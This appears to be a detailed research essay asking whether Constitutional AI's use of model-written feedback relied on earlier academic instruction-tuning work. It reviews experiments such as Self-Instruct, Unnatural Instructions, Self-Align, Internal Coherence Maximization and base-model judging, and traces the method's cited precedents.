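The human-made data produced the best model only on its own test set, where the style of the instructions was familiar. The rewordings helped elsewhere, probably because they stopped the model from relying on one layout. But all three models scored between 29 and 30 when Honovich and colleagues used a version of BIG-bench Hard that other researchers had reworked as question answering with added instructions. The large gap in the table may therefore mostly reflect how well each model handled an unfamiliar format. FLAN-T5, which was trained on 14 million academic examples, did better than all three on BIG-bench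 Hard and LMentry.

The researchers also estimated that a generated core example cost about 2 cents, while one written by a person cost at least 50 cents. For the same money, training on generated data gave better results than training on human-written data, even on the Super-NaturalInstructions test.

### The model that wrote Unnatural Instructions

Honovich and colleagues used text-davinci-002, which they describe as an instruction-tuned variant of GPT-3. The low price is a little misleading, because OpenAI had already paid people to train that model.

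*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports OpenAI's statement that it trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The post corrects an earlier belief that the model had gone through RLHF. Scale, a company that supplies labeled data, gives the same account in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* and adds that OpenAI trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with RLHF.

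Unnatural Instructions, an academic project, depended on an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions, an ability that came from the company's labelers. When Wang and colleagues contrast it with Self-Instruct, they describe it as distilling the knowledge of an instruction-tuned model. Self-Instruct also relied on OpenAI, but for a base model and a fine-tuning service.

Honovich and colleagues tested whether the model generating the data needed instruction training. They generated datasets of 2,000 examples using different models and trained T5 on each. T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, 44.2 when base GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote the outputs, and 4.1 when base GPT-3 wrote everything.

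Differences in the prompts explain most of the apparent conflict between the last result and Self-Instruct, where GPT-3 wrote all the outputs and the data worked. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 the instruction, the input and the word "Output:", with no worked examples. It often began with the correct answer, then repeated itself or digressed. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues first showed it several complete tasks, and they cut off its text when it wrote "Task:", the start of another one.

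The other experiments with base models used a similar method. Schick and Schütze ended the generated text at a quotation mark, and Perez and colleagues ended it at a question mark. Honovich and colleagues thought that trimming GPT-3's outputs might have helped, but they did not try it. Base models could therefore write usable data from examples, as long as the researchers arranged for the text to end in the right place.

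### How good the output has to be

The table shows which part of the data a model wrote in each method.

| Method | Input | Answer or label | Judgment of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Translation model | People | None |
| Self-training | People | The model itself | None |
| Sentence pairs from GPT2-XL | Base model, partly | Label chosen by researchers | None |
| Gopher's test questions | Base model | Base model with a chatbot prompt | Classifier trained on labelled conversations |
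| Self-Instruct | Base model | Base model | None |
| Unnatural Instructions | Instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model | None |
| Constitutional AI | People and a base model | Models trained as assistants | Usually a base model |

Premise 4 is true, but it requires less than it seems to. Training data can be useful even when the inputs are poor, as back-translation and Gopher's questions show, and answers that are wrong more than 40% of the time can still improve a model that is learning to follow instructions. This makes it less surprising that Constitutional AI worked even though the critiques were often inaccurate, particularly since training used only the revisions.

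Judgments are different, because a comparison has only two possible results. If an answer to an open question is right half the time, it still contains a lot of information, since a random answer would almost never be right. A comparison that is right half the time contains none. Suppose a feedback model picks the better of two answers with probability *a* and its errors are random. A preference model trained on many such choices learns to score the better answer higher by

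$$r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}} = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

At 90% accuracy the gap is about 2.2, at 54% it is 0.16, and at 50% it is zero. A small gap can be enough if there are many comparisons. But if the feedback model has a consistent bias, such as preferring longer answers, more comparisons only teach the preference model the same bias.

The audits of Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions therefore provide little evidence about whether models can supply AI feedback. Both datasets include classification tasks, and one generated instruction is to judge whether an experiment is well designed. But neither project used a model to compare answers, and Wang and colleagues left training a reward model to select the better outputs to future work.

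### Whether academic work showed it first

Premise 5 does not hold for the two papers that the account usually names. Both appeared in December 2022, the same month as Constitutional AI, so they came too late for Anthropic to have relied on them when it designed the method.

Companies had also been using model-written data for some time. Anthropic had used it for context distillation in 2021 and for most of its reinforcement learning prompts by April 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on model-written answers before academics used that model to write their own training data. People chose which answers OpenAI kept, so its use of them is evidence that a model's best answers were good enough to train on. This is a weaker claim than saying its typical answers were good enough.

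The broader idea has academic roots. Sennrich and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Schick and Schütze at LMU Munich each showed that a model could improve by training on machine-written text. The self-training paper came from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. This work makes a weaker version of premise 5 plausible, in which academic research helped make generated data a normal thing to try. However, the work covered translation and sentence similarity, and it did not show that a model could criticise a harmful answer or compare two answers.

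Self-Instruct's discussion of its purpose suggests that the influence ran largely from companies' models to academic research. Wang and colleagues hoped to clarify what happened "behind the scenes" of models such as InstructGPT and ChatGPT. They wrote that academia now had to work out why those models succeeded, because the companies had not released their data.

### Learning to follow instructions without human feedback

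Constitutional AI still used human comparisons for helpfulness, although Bai and colleagues expected that "only a pretrained LM and extensive prompting" would be enough. They probably expected this partly because Anthropic had already made its distilled assistant from a base model and 14 invented conversations.

Self-Instruct is close to the experiment they had in mind. It began with a base model, and nobody rated or compared answers to produce its training data. People did write the 175 seed tasks and their answers, but GPT-3 also learned to follow instructions better from text it had written itself. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the seed tasks alone and then with increasing amounts of generated data added, and its responses to the practical instructions kept improving up to about 16,000 instructions.

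The Self-Instruct model's helpfulness is harder to judge. It nearly matched OpenAI's earliest text-davinci model but not the two later ones, which were trained on more human data, including ratings. It was trained mostly on short, single requests, while Anthropic's helpful-only model was trained on conversations. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their model could criticise an answer or rewrite it to remove harm, but one of their published examples gives some reason to doubt its rewriting. Asked to replace words in "David wears a hat everyday" so that they alliterated, the model changed only "everyday" to "every day".

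## Whether a model can give feedback without instruction training

Premise 2 is that pretraining alone does not give a model a usable ability to act on a written principle. Base models have done well at some feedback tasks and badly at others. They can often pick the less harmful of two answers, and one base model wrote answers that followed a list of principles. Base models did worst when they scored texts one at a time against a rubric. None of these experiments had a base model criticise and rewrite harmful answers, as the helpful-only model did in Constitutional AI.

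### Choosing the better of two answers

Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could recognise a good answer. They used 438 conversations that each ended in two possible replies, one of which the researchers considered more helpful, honest and harmless. Of these, 221 came from Anthropic's 2021 work on its prompted assistant. Models could by then get well over 90% of those right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle kinds of harm. In some, the better reply engaged with a sensitive question that the worse one avoided.

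In the test, preference models trained on several hundred thousand human choices scored each reply separately. Base models and helpful-only models were given both replies and chose one by letter, the format later used to produce the training labels. Larger models were more accurate. At 52 billion parameters, the models that chose a letter were slightly less accurate than the preference models, but Bai and colleagues expected larger ones to match them. Writing out reasoning before choosing made the larger models considerably more accurate, and averaging over five such attempts gave a slight further improvement.

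They also tested whether models could recognise harm without training for the task. The first test had 254 conversations, and the assistant had behaved harmfully in half of them. The second had 287, and the model had to choose among nine types of harm. Worked examples and chain of thought both made a large difference on the first test. The researchers suggest this test was confusing without them because the person in the conversation was usually trying to provoke harm, even when the assistant behaved well.

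These results show that a large base model could judge harm, but not how much instruction tuning would have improved its judgment. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared several models on the public version of Anthropic's older conversations, where guessing would score 50%. The models included Meta's LLaMA and the team's own 65-billion-parameter copy of Alpaca, which is LLaMA with instruction tuning.

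| Model | Training after pretraining | All comparisons | Harmlessness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | None | 77% | 71% |
| Alpaca-65B | Instruction tuning | 79% | 76% |
| Anthropic's preference model | Human comparisons | 86% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 87% | 95% |

Instruction tuning added only two points overall and five on harmlessness. The two models that did much better were both trained on human comparisons, so training on preferences may matter more for giving feedback than training on instructions. But the models differ in pretraining, and only those in the first two rows share a base model.

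### Writing answers from principles

Sun and colleagues' main aim was to turn base LLaMA into an assistant. They thought that Constitutional AI needed RLHF first because a model has to be fairly capable already to criticise itself. Their own method, Self-Align, puts the principles in the prompt before the model answers, so there is nothing to criticise or revise. It has four stages:

1. LLaMA writes a large set of requests by the Self-Instruct procedure, starting from the same 175 seed tasks. The researchers add 20 descriptions of questions that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or the law.
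2. LLaMA answers each request after reading 16 principles and five worked examples. In the examples, the assistant first writes "internal thoughts" about which principles apply. One person asks who the US president is in 2025. The thoughts mention that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and cite the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, and the answer then explains the limitation.
3. The researchers delete the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tune the original LLaMA on the requests and answers. The new model no longer needs the prompt, which took up more than 1,700 tokens.
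4. This model's answers are often too short, so the researchers prompt it to give detailed ones and train LLaMA to produce these without the prompt. The technique is context distillation, which Anthropic had used for its first assistant.

People wrote fewer than 300 lines of text for all of this, and no stronger model supplied any answers. The researchers named the result Dromedary. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 72% of Dromedary's answers were truthful, compared with 57% of LLaMA's. On Anthropic's comparisons, Dromedary was right on 83% overall and on 91% of the ones about harmlessness. The version without the last stage had scored higher overall, at 85%.

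GPT-4 judged Dromedary's answers better than those of Alpaca and text-davinci-003, but worse than ChatGPT's. Sun and colleagues did not have people rate the answers. They also left measuring how much each principle contributed to later work, so the model may have learned mostly from the five examples.

Self-Align comes closer than Self-Instruct to the base-model assistant that Bai and colleagues expected to be possible, because it adds written principles. Like Self-Instruct, it counts against premise 2 only if the prompt is allowed to contain worked examples. However, following a principle while writing an answer is a different task from identifying how an existing answer breaks one.

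### Labels that make sense together

Worked examples usually need correct answers, which people have to provide. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a way for a base model to label examples for itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It searches for a set of true and false labels that fit together according to the base model. The score of a labelled set *D* is

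$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

where *x* is a claim, *y* is its label, and *D* with the subscript −*i* is every other claim with its label. The sum measures how well the model predicts each label after reading all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α, which the researchers first set to 50, gives weight to predictability.

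Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. To avoid contradictions, the search must label one claim in each pair as true. If the labels favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, neither pair helps the model predict the other. Labels that favour honesty and correct code predict each other well because they fit the usual meaning of "harmless". Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could mark every claim as true, and on comparisons of answers it almost always ended up giving every claim the same label.

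Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM improves one set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
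4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount δ, keep it with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where the "temperature" *T* decreases during the search. Then return to step 2.

With the researchers' settings, *T* starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. Over those steps, the chance of accepting a change that lowers *U* by 2 drops from 82% to 21%. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search move away from a poor set of labels.

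Wen and colleagues tested this on base versions of Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. In the table, the first column of results shows the base model's accuracy with Anthropic's assistant prompt but no labelled examples of the task. The other columns show its accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, including OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o.

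| Task | No labelled examples | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The first column is good evidence for a strict version of premise 2, since the base models were near chance on two of the three tasks when they had only a description. But the models needed very little help to overcome this. The eight starting examples had random labels, so they could show the model the form of the task but not reliably the right answers. Even when every starting label was wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search later corrected many of the labels.

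The last row is the closest to AI feedback, and there ICM did better than human labels. Each training pair had a label from only one person, whereas the researchers tested both models against the majority view of four people. The human training labels were therefore noisier than the test labels.

ICM also helped to train a chat assistant. The base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained a preference model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a preference model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A preference model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants the same average score. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

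This is the strongest evidence that a model can give feedback without instruction training, though the final scores came from a model rather than people. Another caveat is that the assistants tied even though the preference model trained on human labels was more accurate on average, especially on hard chat questions and mathematics.

Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM should fail. They counted poems that mention the sun as better, but told Llama only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It can bring out a standard that the model already associates with the words of the claim, but it can't discover somebody's private taste. A constitution could state that preference, but this experiment didn't test whether a base model would then apply it. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which answer better follows a constitution, but they have not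 tried it.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments in four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their datasets contains everyday claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice. With only a prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was barely better than chance on these claims, while ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model.

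A second dataset covers different kinds of moral reasoning. ICM raised the same Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, where the model judges which of two events is more pleasant.

In a third test, the models judged statements that a particular group has, or should have, a human right. The base models made errors on 12% of the statements, their chat versions on 10%, and ICM on 4%. This gain is harder to interpret than the others because the desired response is always to affirm the right. A method that tends to give every statement the same label could therefore do well without understanding human rights any better.

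### Scoring against a rubric

The result most favourable to premise 2 comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), which studies how much of people's taste in creative and professional work they can put into words. The study mostly used instruction-tuned judges but also compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The judges scored conference papers, public comments to US government agencies and short stories on 24 criteria for each kind of text, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud.

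As a sanity check, the researchers mixed 30 real texts with 30 texts made of real words in random order. They measured the probability that a real text would get a higher average score than a scrambled one, and required at least 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the results for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

| Texts | Base Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
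| Conference papers | 75% | 99.9% |
| Public comments | 47% | 81% |
| Short stories | 63% | 100% |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that a base model can't judge texts against a rubric at this scale. Their results for the other pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, are less clear. The base version passed on papers and stories and reached 78% on comments, but it only gave scores of 0 and 10. The instruction-tuned version also passed, but it gave most texts the same score. The researchers therefore considered both Llama judges unusable in this form.

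Spangher and colleagues also had another model rewrite the criteria separately for each judge, in case the original wording suited the instruction-tuned ones. This improved Gemma's ability to predict real outcomes, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, by at most one percentage point, and instruction-tuned Gemma still led its base version by 6 to 10 points. The further training may have taught Gemma how to act as a judge, more about the subject, or both, so they do not attribute the gap purely to a change in taste.

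A month earlier, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had found almost the reverse with smaller models. They showed 7-billion-parameter base models two stories, followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and compared the probabilities of A and B as the next token, averaging over both orders of the stories. When one story was just the other with its words shuffled, OLMo 2 chose the real story 95% of the time and Mistral 88%. With "better" instead of "creative", the models chose it 100% and 97% of the time.

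All five versions with further training failed the check on "creative". Four chose the real story between 40% and 48% of the time, largely because they tended to answer A whichever story came first. The fifth, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as "unusual". Every version passed when asked which story was better, so the further training had damaged only the judgment of creativity.

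Model size can't explain the conflicting results, because the 7-billion-parameter models succeeded and the 12-billion-parameter one failed. The form of the task may explain them. A model choosing between two stories only has to detect which is better, whereas a model scoring them separately also has to use the scale consistently. Nik Khah and Bahreini also phrased the judgment as a sentence for the model to complete, a task that pretraining prepares it for. Their stories were at most 220 tokens long, while Spangher and colleagues used whole texts, including some academic papers.

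Model size and subject still matter within a single kind of task. Bai and colleagues found that larger models judged better, and ICM matched reference labels on TruthfulQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but not with the 8-billion-parameter one. Harm may also be easier to judge than literary quality because people discuss it so often on the web. No experiment has changed the form of the judgment while keeping the model, texts and criteria the same, so this way of reconciling the results is partly a guess.

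Both sanity checks are also easier than giving real feedback. The 7-billion-parameter judges could distinguish a story from scrambled words, but neither the base versions nor the trained ones reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt. They were right only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which story was better.

Premise 2 therefore looks true for base models given only an instruction, and perhaps for scoring by rubric. It looks false when a model chooses between two answers with examples in its prompt, as the usual feedback model in Constitutional AI did.

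### Values learned in pretraining

If a base model can judge answers well, it is odd that it doesn't write better ones. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that a model learns a good deal about human values in pretraining but makes little use of this knowledge when it writes. On this account, a written principle gets the model to use the knowledge in judging answers, and training on those judgments then makes the knowledge affect the answers it writes.

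Young states this as a linear model. Inside the language model, a prompt *x* and an answer *y* correspond to a list of numbers, *h*, which can be treated as a point in space. The argument makes three assumptions:

- The true safety of an answer is $h \cdot v^*$ plus random noise, so there is a direction *v*\* in which answers become safer.
- The log-probability that the base model gives an answer is $h \cdot w$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The direction *w* stands for whatever the model tends to write.
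- A principle *c* selects a direction $v_c$. The model prefers the first of two answers with probability $\sigma((h_1 - h_2) \cdot v_c)$, where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Young derives from these assumptions that training on the judgments changes the writing direction from *w* to $w + \lambda v_c$, where λ is larger when training lets the model move further from its starting point. In the simplest case, a small change makes answers safer if $v_c \cdot v^*$ is positive, that is, if the principle points at least partly towards safety.

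Young gives an example in two dimensions. The safe direction is (1, 0), and the model writes in the direction (0.1, 0.995), which is mostly unrelated to safety because most pretraining text is. A good principle selects (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new writing direction is (1.05, 1.305), or (0.63, 0.78) when scaled to length 1, so its safety component rises from 0.1 to 0.63. A bad principle that selects (−0.8, 0.6) would lower the component to about −0.4, and the model would then favour unsafe answers.

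The theory also sets a limit on what any principle can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model's internal numbers capture, and let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation of safety across answers. The trained model then falls short of one trained by a perfect judge by at least

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

If ρ is 0.8, the shortfall is at least 0.11 standard deviations. Larger models should give better feedback if they represent values more accurately, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models did better. Young also suggests that pretraining captures common moral distinctions better than rare ones. Alizadeh and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since ICM helped most with everyday morality and least with utilitarian comparisons.

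The third assumption is the weak point. Young assumes that a principle selects a suitable direction without explaining how, but premise 2 is largely about how that happens. Base Gemma may well represent the difference between a story and scrambled words, but it didn't use that difference reliably when scoring. The theory gives a reason to think that models don't learn their values during instruction tuning, but a model may still need instruction tuning to apply those values when asked.

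If a model's judgments depend on pretraining, its biases should too. Nik Khah and Bahreini found signs of this when they asked models which of two intact stories was better. The base version of OLMo 2 favoured shorter stories, and its final version favoured them more than twice as strongly. The base version of Mistral favoured longer stories, and further training also more than doubled that preference.

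This is only suggestive evidence about preference models, because these judges chose a letter and were not trained to score answers. Each family also judged only stories written by the other, so some of the difference between them may come from the stories rather than from pretraining.

### What recent base models have already read

Most of these experiments used base models from 2024 or later, so they are weaker evidence about 2022. The pretraining data for Llama 3.1 runs to December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so it may include many conversations with chat assistants. The base version of OLMo 2, which passed the scrambled-story check, had already been trained on Flan's instructions.

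Wen and colleagues discuss contamination only in the sense of whether the base models' training data included the test questions. They point out that Llama did badly with only a prompt, and that Anthropic's own comparison data was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data. Neither point rules out that the models were trained on other assistants' conversations, or on other examples of people judging answers.

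An experiment on reasoning shows how much such data can matter. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3. Its mid-training data contains model-written reasoning, and 83% of those passages begin with "Okay". When the researchers made the model begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%.

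They then replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data and repeated the mid-training. When instructed to "Think duck duck goose", the new model reached 17% accuracy, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original data. When instructed to "Think step by step", the new model reached 15%. The base model's response to "Think step by step" therefore depended at least partly on phrases in its mid-training data. Nobody has run the same test on judging, but a base model could have learned to respond to "choose the less harmful answer" in the same way.

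The older results are less open to this objection. Anthropic's feedback models date from 2022, and Meta released LLaMA less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so their training data can't have included much of ChatGPT's output. They still judged harm fairly well, and LLaMA could also write answers from principles. The objection doesn't weaken the evidence from Gemma's failure either. Training on text about assistants should have made Gemma a better judge, so a base model from 2022 would probably have done no better on the rubric.

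A cleaner experiment would control the base model's pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain a large model only on text from before 2021, when OpenAI first deployed an instruction-following model, and then train three copies a little further: one on more ordinary text, one on task collections such as Flan, and one on conversations with assistants. All three would then compare, score, criticise and revise the same answers, both with and without worked examples.

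The principles should come in opposing pairs, such as "choose the gentler answer" and "choose the blunter answer". The worked examples should use different principles from those in the test. The main measure would be how often a model reverses its choice when given the opposite principle. A model that always prefers the nicer answer would never do so. If the copy trained on ordinary text reversed its choices as often as the other two, it would be following the principles without any instruction data.

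The researchers would also need to train an assistant on each copy's feedback and have people compare the results, since a more accurate preference model does not always produce a better assistant. Pretraining a model of 50 billion parameters would be expensive. The later stage would cost much less. In the Olmo experiment, only 10 billion tokens of mid-training were enough to change which instructions worked.

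## What the authors of Constitutional AI drew on

Even if AI feedback can work without academic instruction tuning, Anthropic's researchers might have taken the idea from academic papers. Two of the papers appeared too late to be published sources for Constitutional AI, which Anthropic released on 15 December 2022. Honovich and colleagues posted Unnatural Instructions on 19 December, and Wang and colleagues posted Self-Instruct on 20 December.

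Release dates don't show when people first had an idea. Researchers discuss unfinished work and exchange drafts, so someone at Anthropic could have heard of either project before December. But the experiments for Constitutional AI probably took months, so to influence them, news of either project would have had to reach Anthropic long before the papers were finished.

FLAN and T0 had been public for more than a year by then, so for them the dates leave the question open.

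### The reference list

*Constitutional AI* cites 26 works, including InstructGPT but not FLAN, T0, Natural Instructions or the two papers from the following week. It describes its method as an extension of RLHF and a follow-up to Anthropic's two earlier papers on assistants. It compares the method to InstructGPT and to two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, because all three used human data to train better-behaved models.

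Anthropic's researchers cite FLAN and T0 in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), along with two other Google papers, for the finding that fine-tuning on many simple tasks can "achieve instruction-following behavior". They call this idea closely related to their own preference-model pretraining, an extra stage of training on public comparisons such as Stack Exchange votes.

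Like FLAN and T0, the extra training stage for Anthropic's answer-scoring model uses broad training on one kind of data to make later learning easier, even when the later data looks quite different. In Anthropic's experiments, this stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when they had only 500 comparisons to learn from, and it did nothing for smaller ones. Anthropic's researchers connect FLAN and T0 to their own work only when discussing the scoring model. They got their assistant to follow instructions with a prompt of invented conversations instead. They call the two ideas "related", which is a weaker claim than saying that one inspired the other.

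Anthropic then stops citing FLAN and T0. In the April 2022 RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues cite neither of these academic collections and describe LaMDA and InstructGPT as particularly similar to their work.

This omission is weak evidence that instruction tuning had no influence, because the reference list for *Constitutional AI* also leaves out the GPT-3 paper. Both stages of the method rely on few-shot prompting, which the GPT-3 paper made famous, and at least six of the researchers had worked on that paper, so they must have known about it and been influenced by it. Presumably they thought few-shot prompting was too familiar to need a citation, and by late 2022 they could have thought the same about instruction tuning.

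### Earlier work on criticism and revision

Bai and colleagues cite three papers whose methods they call "very similar to our supervised constitutional step", in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. One is from OpenAI, and the other two are mainly from universities.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to help people judge answers that are hard to check. The main task they gave their models was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model places a story in a medieval kingdom and misses that it takes place in the video game Minecraft. A critique points this out, and a revised answer adds the game.

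The researchers trained their models on human-written examples of each task, including tens of thousands of critiques, revisions and ratings of critiques. People who could read a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the answers. Large models could also use their own critiques to improve their answers, while small models showed no improvement. Revisions made with a critique were better than those made without one when the researchers generated several critiques and picked a good one.

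Saunders and colleagues' method is close to the first stage of Constitutional AI, with two differences. They trained their model on human-written critiques, while Anthropic's helpful-only model had only a few examples in its prompt. They also meant the critiques to assist human judges, whereas Bai and colleagues used critiques to produce training data without a human checking each answer.

Saunders and colleagues also turned a model's judgment into a number by dividing its probability of "Yes" by the sum of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Bai and colleagues did the same with the letters A and B. The OpenAI team also found that its models seemed to recognise flaws that they did not express as critiques. This may be why Anthropic's model in Constitutional AI could write a poor critique and a good revision of the same answer.

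The second paper came out two months before the OpenAI one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, worked mostly at New York University. Their starting point was that a comparison between two answers conveys very little, since it records which one a person preferred but not why. They proposed a method with three steps:

1. A person writes feedback on a model's answer, and a model writes 20 revisions in response.
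2. A program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to the feedback, on the theory that feedback often describes the ideal answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions.

They used this to train GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts, with only 100 pieces of feedback. Human judges preferred its summaries to those written by people 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT with no further training. The margins of error are wide because there were only 100 test posts. The revisions took up at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time. Revisions that a model wrote without seeing any feedback did so 15% of the time.

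The first stage of Constitutional AI is almost the same method, except that a model's critique, guided by a written principle, replaces the human feedback. In the final step, both methods train a model on the revision and discard the criticism.

A follow-up paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), found that the selection step, which chose revisions by their similarity to the feedback, no longer worked well. The paper suggests that this is because many different people wrote the new feedback, while the researchers had written the 2022 feedback themselves. Constitutional AI had no such selection step.

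Scheurer and colleagues also ran a small test relevant to whether rewriting requires instruction training. They gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. The largest GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%. That difference could easily be chance, so instruction training made no visible difference on this task. Size mattered a great deal, since the smaller versions of both models nearly always failed. The test doesn't show that a base model could have done the helpful-only model's job, because deleting named words is much easier than working out what is wrong with an answer.

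### Ethical principles in the prompt

The third paper is less about revision and more about the idea of a constitution. In *Ethical-Advice Taker*, Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) at the University of California, Los Angeles and the Allen Institute for AI asked whether a sentence of ethical advice could change a model's behaviour. They took the name from computer scientist John McCarthy's proposal for a machine that people could instruct by telling it facts.

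In one of their examples, an atheist man gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and the question is who sneaked across the border illegally. Nothing in the text answers this, so a model that favours either man is relying on a stereotype. The researchers added a sentence of advice against such prejudice and checked whether the model then rated both men equally likely to have done it.

They also included controls. A prejudiced sentence should push the model towards one of the men, and advice about an unrelated subject, such as gender, should change nothing. A model that had only learned to give both men the same score would fail these checks. Bai and colleagues do not report any such test for their own principles.

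The results were mostly negative. The researchers had trained RoBERTa, a model of a few hundred million parameters, to answer questions about a text, but it hardly responded to the advice, and nor did the largest version of T5. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about religion, RoBERTa could follow new advice about religion and, to some extent, about ethnicity, but almost none about gender. In June 2021, the published academic evidence was that language models could not follow ethical advice. Anthropic later succeeded with a far larger model that had also learned to follow instructions, but the two papers can't show whether the model's size or its instruction training made the difference.

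In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), which Bai and colleagues do not cite, Timo Schick and others at LMU Munich reported more encouraging results. They asked pretrained models whether a text contained a particular fault, such as a threat or an insult, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They concluded that large models could detect undesirable content in their own output when given only a description of it. This is perhaps the closest early precedent for the feedback model in Constitutional AI, because it combined a base model, a written standard and a judgment taken from the model's probabilities.

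The researchers used this to change what a model wrote, but did not train on the output. They made a word less likely if its probability rose when the prompt openly encouraged the bad behaviour. Schick and Schütze made a similar correction when they had GPT2-XL write pairs of sentences. The tests of self-diagnosis covered only two English datasets, and the researchers warned that the technique reduces bias without removing it.

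### Reasoning and supervision by models

For comparisons that use chain of thought, Bai and colleagues credit a January 2022 paper by Jason Wei and others at Google, who showed that large models solve more problems when the worked examples they are given include the reasoning. The phrase "Let's think step by step", which they also use, comes from Takeshi Kojima and others at the University of Tokyo and Google, who found in May 2022 that it could get models to produce such reasoning without any worked examples.

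Bai and colleagues also mention "Large Language Models Can Self-Improve", an October 2022 paper by Jiaxin Huang and others at Google and the University of Illinois. A model answered the same question many times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to its most common answer. Its performance on reasoning tests improved without any human-supplied answers. The paper clearly shows that a model's output can be good enough to train on, but it appeared only eight weeks before Constitutional AI, so Bai and colleagues more likely cited it as parallel work than as a source.

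Bai and colleagues trace the broader aim of having AI systems supervise each other to two earlier proposals, both from OpenAI in 2018. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for copies of a model to answer. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The first experiments used simple algorithmic problems and images of handwritten digits, because no language model of the time could have done amplification or debate well.

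In the December 2021 paper, a year before Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers pointed out that some plans for aligning advanced AI have models train or evaluate each other, and gave this as a reason to study preference models.

DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, published in September 2022, is the closest precedent from a company for a written list of rules. People judged whether the chatbot had broken specific rules, and models learned to predict those judgments. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and add that they chose their principles ad hoc, while DeepMind had designed its rules carefully.

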